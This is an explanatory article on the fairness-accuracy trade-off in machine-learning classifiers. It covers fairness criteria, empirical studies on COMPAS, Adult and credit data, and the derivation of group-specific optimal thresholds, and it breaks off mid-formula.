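# The Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off in Machine Learning, and Whether It Comes from the Data

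## What accuracy and fairness mean for a classifier

The fairness-accuracy trade-off in machine learning is the drop in accuracy on test data that often occurs when developers adjust a model to treat groups of people more equally. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, list reports of it from criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising, and note that many researchers assume it holds in most real settings. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about whether the cause lies in the world or in the data that describe it. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "accuracy", "fairness" and "trade-off" to mean several different things.

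### Scores, thresholds and labels

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and applicants to refuse. Most classifiers first use what the lender knows about an applicant, called features (income, debts, past payments), to compute a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. They then compare the score with a threshold to make a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.45 does not. Raising the threshold leads to fewer loans to people who default, but more refusals of people who would have repaid.

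Developers fit the model to past cases with recorded outcomes, holding back some of those cases as a test set. Measured accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded labels, which are the outcomes written down in the test set. Cooper and Abrams (2021) call this "label alignment" in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*. A recorded label can differ from the true label, which is the outcome the lender cares about.

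Cooper and Abrams give the example of redlining, in which American lenders refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model that learns from such records will go on refusing people who would have repaid, and a test on the same records will count those refusals as correct. A recorded label can also stand in for something nobody observed, as when a dataset holds arrests but the user wants to know about crimes. Often there is no label at all. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a lender may know the characteristics of many applicants but see repayment only for the relatively few who borrowed, with fewer outcomes for some groups than for others.

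### Two groups of applicants

A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, and whom the law or common morality forbids discriminating against on that basis. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label.

An invented population has 1,000 loan applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. The records list 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B as repaying, so the base rates are 50 percent and 30 percent. Every applicant has a label, including those a lender would have turned away, which makes the data more complete than any real lender's. Nothing in the data explains why the rates differ. People in group B may have lower incomes, or the records may be wrong about some of them. Measured accuracy is the same in either case.

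### Four criteria of fairness

In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant is recorded as having repaid. P( … | … ) is the share of people meeting the condition after the bar who also meet the condition before it.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

A lender who approves 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A must approve 400 of the 1,000 in group B, whatever the records show about repayment.

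Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning equal rates of approval among the people recorded as repaying:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B)

If 400 of the 500 repayers in group A get loans, 240 of the 300 repayers in group B must get them. The lender may treat defaulters in the two groups differently.

Equalized odds closes that gap by adding equal false positive rates, the rates of approval among people recorded as not repaying:

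P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Now the lender must also approve the same share of defaulters in each group, for instance 50 of the 500 in group A and 70 of the 700 in group B.

Accuracy parity requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | B)

Under equal error rates, the lender must be wrong equally often about each group, but the kind of mistake does not matter. If each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender's only mistakes are refusing 100 good payers in group A and lending to 100 defaulters in group B, the error rate is 10 percent in each group. The requirement is met, although everyone wrongly refused is in group A.

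These criteria conflict with one another even before accuracy comes into it. Suppose the lender makes exactly the decisions used above to illustrate equalized odds:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers approved | 400 of 500 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Non-repayers approved | 50 of 500 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| All applicants approved | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |
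| Wrong decisions | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

The first two rows show that equal opportunity and equalized odds hold exactly. The third shows that demographic parity fails by 14 percentage points, and the fourth that accuracy parity fails by 2. In practice, researchers usually require the gap between the two sides of a formula to stay below some tolerance, rather than requiring exact equality.

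*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because of two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, when repayment is more common in one group, demographic parity forbids even a classifier that is right about every applicant. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and accuracy parity always allow that classifier.

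Hardt and colleagues' approach also has a drawback. Unlike demographic parity, the other criteria use labels, so if the labels are wrong, the measure of fairness is wrong as well as the measure of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams raise this objection against equal opportunity in particular. If the records list creditworthy Black applicants as defaulters, those applicants are left out of the group whose approval rate the criterion protects.

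Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on any criterion that uses only group, outcome and score, as all four of these do. They constructed two populations. In one, the most accurate score adjusts directly for an applicant's group, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only a feature such as wealth, which predicts repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the joint statistics of group, outcome and score are identical. Any criterion computed from those statistics therefore gives the same result for both populations and can't identify the cause of a disparity.

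### The most accurate classifier and the frontier

Suppose a lender had unlimited data and knew, for every combination of features and group, what share of applicants repay. The most accurate rule would be to approve applicants whenever that share is at least one half. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no other classifier using the same information makes fewer errors on the same distribution of data. It still makes some errors. If 100 applicants have the same features and group, and 70 of them will repay, the rule approves all 100 and is wrong about 30. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable errors over the whole population.

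The threshold of one half treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A lender who loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would set a higher threshold, so even without considering fairness, accuracy is a simplified measure of what a lender wants.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is constructed without any fairness requirement. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can violate demographic parity or equal opportunity, and that the most accurate classifier satisfying either criterion often has the same form with the threshold shifted for each group. The accuracy lost in moving to a classifier that meets a criterion is called the "cost of fairness", and it is always relative to particular labels and a particular starting model. Cooper and Abrams observe that one could as reasonably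 speak of a "cost of accuracy", and that the usual phrase puts the burden of justification on fairness.

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gave an early formal account of how to compare classifiers on both accuracy and fairness. One classifier strictly dominates another if it is at least as accurate and no more discriminatory, and better on at least one of the two counts. The classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates form the frontier, along which improving either accuracy or fairness worsens the other. If one classifier beats all the others on both counts, the frontier is a single point and there is no trade-off.

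A frontier also depends on which classifiers the lender may use. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex. According to Fallah and colleagues, it is commonly read as also ruling out separate models for separate groups. The same difficulty arises in Kamiran and Calders's theory, where the optimal classifiers use the protected attribute to make each decision. Kamiran and Calders did not want a deployed system to do this, so they treated the results as an upper limit that practical methods could approach but not exceed.

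### Three claims with one name

The trade-off goes back to work on "discrimination-aware classification" by Faisal Kamiran, Toon Calders, Sicco Verwer and their colleagues around 2009 and 2010. They wanted to train an accurate classifier on data that contained unlawful discrimination without repeating that discrimination. They defined discrimination as a difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions, so their target was demographic parity. Kamiran and Calders switched the labels of borderline cases in the training data, or gave some cases more weight than others. Calders and Verwer, in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), altered a simple probabilistic classifier in three ways, one of which treats the unbiased label as a hidden variable and estimates it from the data.

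According to a 2009 paper from this line of work, these methods all had in common that "to some extent accuracy must be traded-off for lowering the dependency" of decisions on group (quoted in Zhao and Gordon, 2019, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*). This was a remark about particular methods. Kamiran and Calders then added theory, showing that even someone who starts from a perfect classifier must give up accuracy in proportion to the discrimination removed. Cooper and Abrams found in 2021 that later work went further and called the trade-off "inherent" or "unavoidable", mostly because experiments had shown one, and seldom explained in theory when it should appear.

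The term "fairness-accuracy trade-off" has been used for at least three different claims. The first is that, on a given distribution of data, no classifier is both fair and the most accurate. The second is that making a model in use fairer will lower its measured accuracy. The third is that fairer decisions serve their purpose less well, so that a fairer lender ends up with more bad loans or a fairer employer with weaker staff. People easily confuse these claims, but the first can be true where the other two are false.

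The claim that a fairness criterion limits accuracy is mathematical, and whether it is true depends on the criterion and the data. If the features in the loan example predicted every recorded outcome, the most accurate classifier would approve 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. Demographic parity rules out that classifier and therefore limits accuracy, while equalized odds allows it. Features rarely predict outcomes perfectly, though, and with ordinary features the most accurate classifier may well violate equalized odds too.

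The claim about practice can be false even where the limit is real, because the model in use may be far from the frontier. Suppose the best possible classifier for the loan population is right about 85 percent of applicants but violates demographic parity, and the best one that satisfies parity is right about 80 percent. The limit is then 5 percentage points of accuracy. A lender whose present model is right about 72 percent and also violates parity can still switch to the 80 percent classifier, gaining 8 points of accuracy and satisfying parity. Some shortfall from the frontier is normal. Fallah and colleagues note that computing a frontier exactly would take infinite data, so a model built from a sample can only approximate a point on it. The size of the shortfall in a given case has to be determined empirically.

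Smith and colleagues found much room to improve both accuracy and fairness in American property tax, where assessors predict the sale prices of homes and tend to overvalue, and so overtax, the cheaper ones. In their simulations, when adding a property feature made a model more accurate, it almost always made the tax fairer too. Their models predict prices rather than classify, and they leave open whether better models would eventually reach a point where more accuracy means less fairness. But an assessor's office with a crude model does not yet have to choose between the two.

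The claim about purpose can also fail because accuracy is measured against recorded labels, while the purpose concerns the true ones. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that wants to automate the matching of candidates to jobs. Its records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, and companies had systematically favoured white men for seats on their boards. The most accurate classifier on those records also favours white men, and a fairer one does lose measured accuracy. But if the men were no better suited to the work than the people passed over, the fairer classifier may choose directors who are just as good or better. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a simulation by Wick and colleagues in which accuracy and fairness rose together once the test set had fair labels.

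The claim about purpose is sometimes true. Another of Kamiran and Calders's examples is a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. The labels are correct, and if family support varies with ethnicity, the fairer policy of ignoring ethnicity makes the bank worse at predicting actual repayment. Kamiran and Calders still regard using ethnicity as unethical and illegal.

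A lot therefore depends on whether the recorded labels are correct, which can rarely be determined from the records alone. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable" when the labels come from a biased process. They still used measured accuracy as their standard, because any alternative would have required assuming which people's labels were wrong.

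## Measured costs of fairness on standard datasets

Researchers can measure how much a fairness criterion reduces a model's agreement with the recorded labels, even when nobody knows whether those labels are right. Published estimates range from no loss to several percentage points of accuracy. A study of bail decisions expressed the effect as additional violent crime.

### Bail decisions in Broward County

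Many American judges consult a risk score when deciding whether a defendant should await trial in jail or at home. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked how much public safety a court would lose if its detention rule had to meet a fairness criterion. They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had compiled to examine COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10. The sample held 3,377 Black and white defendants who had either been arrested again for a violent crime within two years of their risk assessment or spent at least two years at liberty without such an arrest. The label therefore records arrests as a proxy for crimes. Detention is the positive decision, so a false positive is someone who is jailed but would not have had such an arrest.

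Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own risk model on everything in the records except race, then compared several rules for turning its estimates into decisions. Each rule had to detain 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS had classed as medium or high risk. With no fairness requirement, a court prevents as much violent crime as possible by detaining everyone above a single risk threshold. They proved that a court which also wants to meet a fairness criterion, while giving up as little of that prevention as possible, must in general set different thresholds for Black and white defendants. They chose the thresholds on 70 percent of the data, measured the results on the other 30 percent, and averaged over 100 random splits.

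The single threshold detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white ones. Removing these disparities had the following estimated costs:

| Criterion | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
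| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk detainee takes the place of someone more dangerous. Applied to the whole sample, demographic parity would detain about 1,013 people, about 172 of them low risk. The crime figures are relative. A 9 percent increase means 9 percent more violent crime than released defendants would otherwise commit, which is far less than nine more crimes per hundred defendants.

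A court with no fairness requirement can choose any rule, including the fair ones, so if the risk estimates are good, adding a requirement can only make the outcome worse or leave it unchanged. The data are needed to estimate the size of the loss, which depends on some debatable choices. For the third criterion, the researchers had to decide which facts about a defendant could legitimately justify different treatment, and they allowed only prior convictions. If they had allowed every feature, the criterion would have imposed no constraint and caused no loss. They also counted only the immediate effects of each decision. Still, if arrests for violence track violent crime about equally well in both groups, these are estimates of how much worse bail decisions serve their purpose under a fairness requirement, and very few of the other studies can provide estimates of that kind.

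### Comparisons of many methods

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out the best rule for each criterion. Developers more often reach for a ready-made fairness intervention, meaning some change to the data, the training or the decision thresholds that should make a model fairer. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran four of these, including one by Calders and Verwer, alongside ordinary classifiers. They used five datasets:

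- Adult, which holds American census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
- German Credit, with 1,000 people classed as good or bad credit risks
- two versions of the Broward County records, usually called COMPAS
- the exam results of 118 firefighters, from a Supreme Court case about promotions

Friedler and colleagues found that no algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. A single algorithm's results varied a great deal across ten random splits of the same data, so any comparison based on one split is hard to trust. Some versions of one algorithm were also more accurate when race was recorded only as "white" or "not white". The study did not count how often accuracy fell.

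In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied 17 interventions to seven kinds of model on five datasets, treating sex, race and age separately. This gave 938 combinations, and they ran each one 50 times. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 66 percent of combinations. Across eleven measures of performance, the share of combinations with a significant fall averaged 53 percent.

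Methods designed to improve fairness often did not improve it significantly. On average over four measures, fairness improved significantly in 46 percent of combinations, with 59 percent for demographic parity and only 24 percent for accuracy parity. In a quarter of cases, fairness and performance both got worse. It is hard to call those performance losses a trade-off, since fairness did not improve. The 66 percent figure therefore partly reflects interventions that didn't work.

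It also doesn't show how much accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues graded the size of each change against the spread between repeated runs, which is small on a big dataset. Their Adult test sets held about 13,500 people, so chance alone would move accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points from one run to the next. A drop of a quarter of a point could therefore count as "large".

The effect on performance varied widely between interventions. Kamiran and Calders's method, which gives some training cases more weight than others, significantly lowered performance in 27 percent of scenarios. A method that re-encodes people's features to hide their group caused large falls in 89 percent, though it also improved fairness more often than any other method. The rankings also depended on how performance was measured. One version of a method that changes borderline decisions ranked second of 17 at preserving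 the average of the model's success rates on positive and negative cases, but eleventh at preserving accuracy.

The newest method in these two comparisons dates from 2021, so they are now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight interventions, several of them newer, on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit customers. It also tested eight ways of prompting a language model to make the same predictions. The table gives the paper's averages where sex is the protected attribute. The gap is the difference between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

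| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional, Adult | 84.9% | 83.4% | 18.1 | 10.8 |
| Conventional, COMPAS | 64.6% | 64.4% | 28.4 | 12.7 |
| Conventional, Credit | 81.3% | 81.0% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Language model, Adult | 76.8% | 78.5% | 26.2 | 15.4 |
| Language model, COMPAS | 64.2% | 61.4% | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Language model, Credit | 77.9% | 66.9% | 8.7 | 3.7 |

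For the conventional models, accuracy falls by 0.2 to 1.5 points on average, while the gap shrinks by roughly half. Individual results vary widely. On Adult, an intervention that changes borderline decisions cut the gap to 3.6 points but lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Adversarial training, which trains a second model to predict each person's sex from the first model's predictions and trains the first to prevent this, cut the gap to 4.8 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.8. But it also more than doubled the gap in true positive rates, from 9.6 to 21.8 points, so it made the model less fair by the standard of equal opportunity. On COMPAS, one method reduced the gap to 6 points while accuracy rose by half a point. With about 1,230 people in each test set and only three runs, that rise could easily be chance.

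Overall accuracy also doesn't show which groups do worse after a fairness intervention. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), a study of eight interventions on tabular data, found that gains for one group came with losses for another.

### Language models and image classifiers

The language model in the table is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Li and colleagues gave it each person's record as text and asked for a prediction, at first with no examples. The "after" figures come from prompts with 16 labelled examples, which most of the eight methods choose or relabel to improve fairness.

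The 11-point drop in accuracy on the credit data probably has little to do with fairness, because accuracy fell even further, to 64.4 percent, when the 16 examples were a random sample. On Adult, examples of any kind mostly improved accuracy. The "before" and "after" models differ in what information they have about the task as well as in how fair they are, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fairness on accuracy.

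Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tests with four stronger models. Given no examples, GPT-5 classified 83.3 percent of people correctly, close to the conventional models' 84.9 percent, but its gap between men and women was 26.2 points, compared with 18.1 for theirs. Conventional interventions were still more accurate and fairer on average than prompting.

Earlier studies of language models reported more encouraging results, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to the test sets. Those studies tested on equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. When Li and colleagues tested the same methods on data with the natural mix of people, the average gap in favourable predictions more than doubled. A balanced test set removes the difference in base rates, so even an accurate model will tend to look fairer on it.

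In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained deep neural networks to classify images from seven datasets, with and without a dozen or so fairness interventions. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has wavy hair, with gender as the protected attribute. Without an intervention, the model was right 86.57 percent of the time. Eleven interventions lowered that figure, nine of them by less than one percentage point.

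The two methods that aimed most directly at equal prediction rates show how the loss of accuracy can grow with the gain in fairness. On Tan and colleagues' scale for demographic parity, 100 means equal rates, and the untreated model scored 67. One method raised the score to 76 and lowered accuracy to 85.62 percent. The other raised it to 93 and lowered accuracy to 80.26 percent, a loss of more than six points. Yet on a different dataset, where the task was to tell whether a person's face is visible, the second method slightly improved both accuracy and parity.

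Tan and colleagues tuned the starting model with unusual care. They searched over training settings before applying any intervention, and found that the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training) affected both accuracy and fairness. Many interventions did no better than this tuned model. A study that starts from a carelessly trained model can therefore make an intervention appear to improve fairness without reducing accuracy, when better training alone could have produced some of the improvement. Their own figures may also understate the loss of accuracy, because for each intervention they reported the settings that did least harm to either group, where such settings existed, and a developer with less computing time might not find them.

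### Loan applications in 2026

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used data closer to a working lender's. Its sample was 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2 percent. Alcarva measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Fairness was measured by the disparate-impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means demographic parity.

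| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial training | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The untreated models had unequal approval rates even though none of them used sensitive attributes. Reweighting the training cases raised the ratio of approval rates to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Alcarva concluded that the trade-off is weaker than people assume.

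How weak the trade-off looks depends on which model the lender already uses. Switching to the adversarially trained model lowers AUC by 0.027 for a lender using the neural network, but raises it by 0.031 for one using the logistic regression, who also gets a much more equal approval rate. The results come from only one lender, and AUC measures only how well a model ranks applicants, not how many more bad loans the lender would make at its actual threshold, which is the figure a bank would want.

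### The trouble with Adult

The studies by Friedler, Chen, and Li and their respective colleagues all used the Adult dataset. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from census data and donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a benchmark for learning algorithms. Its label describes people's income, and it records no decisions by lenders or employers. A loss of accuracy on Adult therefore can't show that fairer decisions serve their purpose less well.

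*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that the income cut-off in the Adult dataset, which more than 300 fairness papers had used, shapes the results. The data come from 1994, when the median income was $26,000. The cut-off of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be correct for 89 percent of women by predicting that all of them earn less. A standard logistic regression was correct for 85 percent of people overall, but for 92.7 percent of women and 91.4 percent of Black people. This reverses the usual pattern, in which models do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

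Ding and colleagues traced the original survey and rebuilt the dataset with people's actual incomes, so they could move the cut-off anywhere between $6,000 and $70,000. At each cut-off they trained a model and applied three interventions. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

Part of the reason is probably that a model has little accuracy to lose when the income cut-off is $50,000. In the version of Adult that Chen and colleagues used, 75.2 percent of people earn less than that. A classifier that predicts "less" for everyone is right that often, and it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly because everyone gets the same prediction. An ordinary model is right about 85 percent of the time, so meeting any of these criteria never requires giving up more than about 10 points of accuracy,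 however strict the tolerance. If the cut-off were near the median income, the same classifier would be right only about half the time, and a model could lose much more.

As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built new datasets from recent census surveys, some with more than a million people. When they predicted income separately in each state, the same intervention had very different effects on accuracy and fairness between states. A single figure for the accuracy lost to demographic parity in income prediction would therefore be misleading, even within one country and for one kind of label. German Credit has a simpler problem, which is its size. Chen and colleagues' split leaves a test set of 300 people, so three changed predictions can change accuracy by a percentage point.

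### Same records for training and testing

In nearly all of these studies, the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) consider the resulting trade-off unsurprising. Researchers usually study fairness in settings where they believe the labels are biased, so a fairer model loses measured accuracy for the same reason as in Kamiran and Calders's employment bureau. Of the seven earlier benchmarks that Defrance and colleagues reviewed, six lacked a less biased set of labels to test against, and the seventh used synthetic data. The few experiments that use less biased labels can produce different results.

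A drop in accuracy measured on the same records still shows a developer how a change will affect test scores. If the labels are sound, it may also be a reasonable estimate of the drop in real use.

However, the loss measured in a benchmark combines the effect of the fairness criterion with the shortcomings of the method. The two interventions on Adult that lost 0.8 and 7.3 points left gaps of similar size, so most of the larger loss was avoidable. Defrance and colleagues cite work by Cruz and Hardt, who found that interventions on the data or the training never achieve a better trade-off than the simpler method of taking a model already on the frontier and giving each group its own threshold. If so, many of the losses in these comparisons are larger than the criterion requires, and finding the smallest possible loss takes a calculation rather than another benchmark.

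## How the best achievable trade-off is calculated

The calculation starts from the probability that an applicant with particular features, in a particular group, has a positive recorded label. Statisticians write this probability as η(x, a), where x stands for the features and a for the group. No lender knows η exactly, but one who did could calculate, without training a model, the smallest loss of accuracy that a fairness criterion requires.

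### What one changed decision costs

If the lender approves an applicant, the decision is wrong with probability 1 − η. If the lender refuses, it is wrong with probability η. Approving instead of refusing therefore changes the expected number of errors by

(1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η

Approving an applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. This is negative when η is above 1/2, so the most accurate rule approves everyone at or above that level. A fairness criterion may require the lender to depart from this rule for some people, and each departure adds more expected errors the further η is from 1/2. Approving a refused applicant with η = 0.45 adds 0.10 expected errors, so doing this for 10 percent of a group lowers that group's accuracy by one percentage point. If those applicants have η = 0.20 instead, each approval adds 0.60 expected errors and the group's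 accuracy falls by six points.

### Why the best fair rule has a threshold for each group

Suppose the most accurate rule approves a larger share of group A than of group B, and the lender wants demographic parity. A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the gap. Instead of minimising the error rate alone, the lender minimises

error rate + λ × (approval rate in A − approval rate in B)

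The multiplier λ (lambda) is the penalty on each unit of the gap. At λ = 0 the lender ignores the gap, and as λ rises the gap shrinks. The lender raises λ only until the gap is within the chosen tolerance.

Let p_A be group A's share of all applicants. Approving one more person in group A changes the expected errors by 1 − 2η. It also widens the gap, which on the same scale costs λ/p_A. The approval is worth making only if the two add up to zero or less:

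1 − 2η + λ/p_A ≤ 0, or equivalently η ≥ 1/2 + λ/(2p_A)

Approving someone in group B narrows the gap, so the sign of the adjustment changes:

η ≥ 1/2 − λ/(2p_B)

The best fair rule is again a threshold on η, but the threshold is higher for group A and lower for group B. The lender's features matter only through η, however many there are.

For equal opportunity, the gap is between true positive rates, and an approval affects that gap only if the applicant repays. An applicant with η = 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as one with η = 0.3. Let r_A be the share of all applicants who both belong to group A and repay, and r_B the same for group B. The thresholds become

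η ≥ 1 / (2 − λ/r_A) in group A

η ≥ 1 / (2 + λ/r_B) in group B

Sharma and colleagues give both pairs of formulas. They build on a general theorem that Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had shown that exact fairness leads to a separate threshold for each group, but they gave no formula for the thresholds. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues had found a formula for equal opportunity. Zeng and colleagues covered any tolerated level of disparity and a family of criteria.

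Zeng and colleagues' proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows how to detect as many real effects as possible while keeping the rate of false alarms fixed. They adapt it to maximize accuracy while keeping the gap between groups fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose the lender's features sort the 2,000 invented loan applicants into four levels of risk:

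| Probability of repaying (η) | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 600 |

As before, 500 people in group A and 300 in group B repay. The most accurate rule approves everyone in the top two rows and makes 300 errors on average, so it is right 85 percent of the time.

The groups are the same size, so the thresholds for demographic parity are 1/2 + λ for group A and 1/2 − λ for group B. No decision changes until λ reaches 0.2. Just above 0.2, group A's threshold rises above 0.7 and group B's drops below 0.3. The lender now refuses 100 people in group A who would probably have repaid, and approves 150 in group B who probably won't. Each of these 250 changes adds 0.4 expected errors, for a total of 100, and accuracy falls to 80 percent.

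For equal opportunity, the lender has to equalize the true positive rates, which start at 86 percent in group A and 65 percent in group B. Refusing the same 100 people lowers group A's rate to 72 percent. The lender then needs to approve only 70 of the 150 people in group B with η = 0.3 to raise that group's rate to 72 percent.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
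| Most accurate | 500 | 250 | 85% |
| Demographic parity | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 400 | 320 | 81.6% |

The lender can't tell those 150 people in group B apart, so it would have to pick the 70 at random. Zeng and colleagues confirm that the best fair rule may have to be partly random when many people have scores exactly at a threshold. Both fair rules achieve equality partly by treating group A worse, since 70 of the 100 people newly refused would have repaid.

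A lender can also close only part of the gap in approval rates. The most accurate rule leaves a gap of 25 points, and closing it fully lowers accuracy by 5 points, or 0.2 points for each point of gap. If the lender tolerates a gap of 10 points, accuracy falls by 3 points. The rate is constant here only because every changed decision lowers accuracy by the same amount. With a wider range of probabilities, the lender would start with the people whose probabilities are closest to 1/2, and each further reduction in the gap would lower accuracy by more. Zeng and colleagues proved that, for this family of criteria, the accuracy lost with each further step towards fairness never decreases along the frontier.

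### Criteria that need other rules

The most accurate rule already makes as few errors as possible in each group, 140 in group A and 160 in group B, so moving a threshold can't reduce either number. The most accurate way to achieve accuracy parity is to make 20 more errors in group A, which lowers overall accuracy by one point.

The derivation also depends on the gap being a simple sum over the people approved. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, show that this holds for approval rates, true and false positive rates and overall accuracy. It doesn't hold for predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved people repay in each group, because calculating that share means dividing by the number of people approved, which changes with the lender's rule. Celis and colleagues handle this case by solving a series of simpler problems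 instead.

Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for a very wide range of fairness criteria, every rule on the frontier uses a threshold for each group, but may approve the people below a threshold instead of those above it. For example, a lender could meet predictive parity by approving the riskiest applicants in the group whose borrowers would otherwise repay more often. This is mathematically optimal, but few people would call it fair to the safer applicants the lender turns away. Earlier methods that only considered approving people above a threshold could miss part of the frontier for criteria like predictive parity.

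### When the cost is zero

If the most accurate rule already meets the fairness criterion to within the tolerance, then λ = 0, the rule needs no adjustment, and no accuracy is lost. This happens for demographic parity when the same share of each group has η of at least 1/2, and for equal opportunity when the same share of each group's repayers does. Changing a decision also leaves expected accuracy the same if η is exactly 1/2, but few people are likely to have exactly that value.

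In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) found that the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint depends on how closely the probability of a positive label aligns with the probability of belonging to a particular group, given a person's features. For example, if the loan applicants most likely to repay are also those most likely to belong to group A, the most accurate rule mainly approves group A, and the lender can equalise approval rates only by reversing decisions that were probably correct. If the two probabilities are unrelated, the most accurate rule already approves the groups at similar rates. The constraint also has less effect when group membership is hard to predict from the features.

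One of Menon and Williamson's examples places people evenly along a scale from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 has a positive label, and everyone above a second cut-off belongs to the protected group. When both cut-offs are at 0, label and group are the same, so equal treatment conflicts with accuracy as much as possible. As the second cut-off moves up the scale, the lender can achieve more fairness, on their measure, before accuracy starts to fall. After that, the loss of accuracy grows in a straight line as fairness increases, because every label is certain and so every changed decision is a full error. When they replaced the certain labels with probabilities that rise smoothly along the scale, the loss followed a curve instead.

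Alignment depends on the whole distribution, of which a difference in base rates is only one part. Unequal base rates set a minimum number of errors for any rule that meets demographic parity, but the actual loss of accuracy also depends on where individual probabilities fall.

Menon and Williamson also worked out the best rule for a lender who may not use group membership as an input, as American lending law requires. The threshold then varies from person to person. Write q for the probability that someone with a given set of features belongs to group A. If the groups are equal in size, the rule for demographic parity is to approve when

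η ≥ 1/2 + λ(2q − 1)

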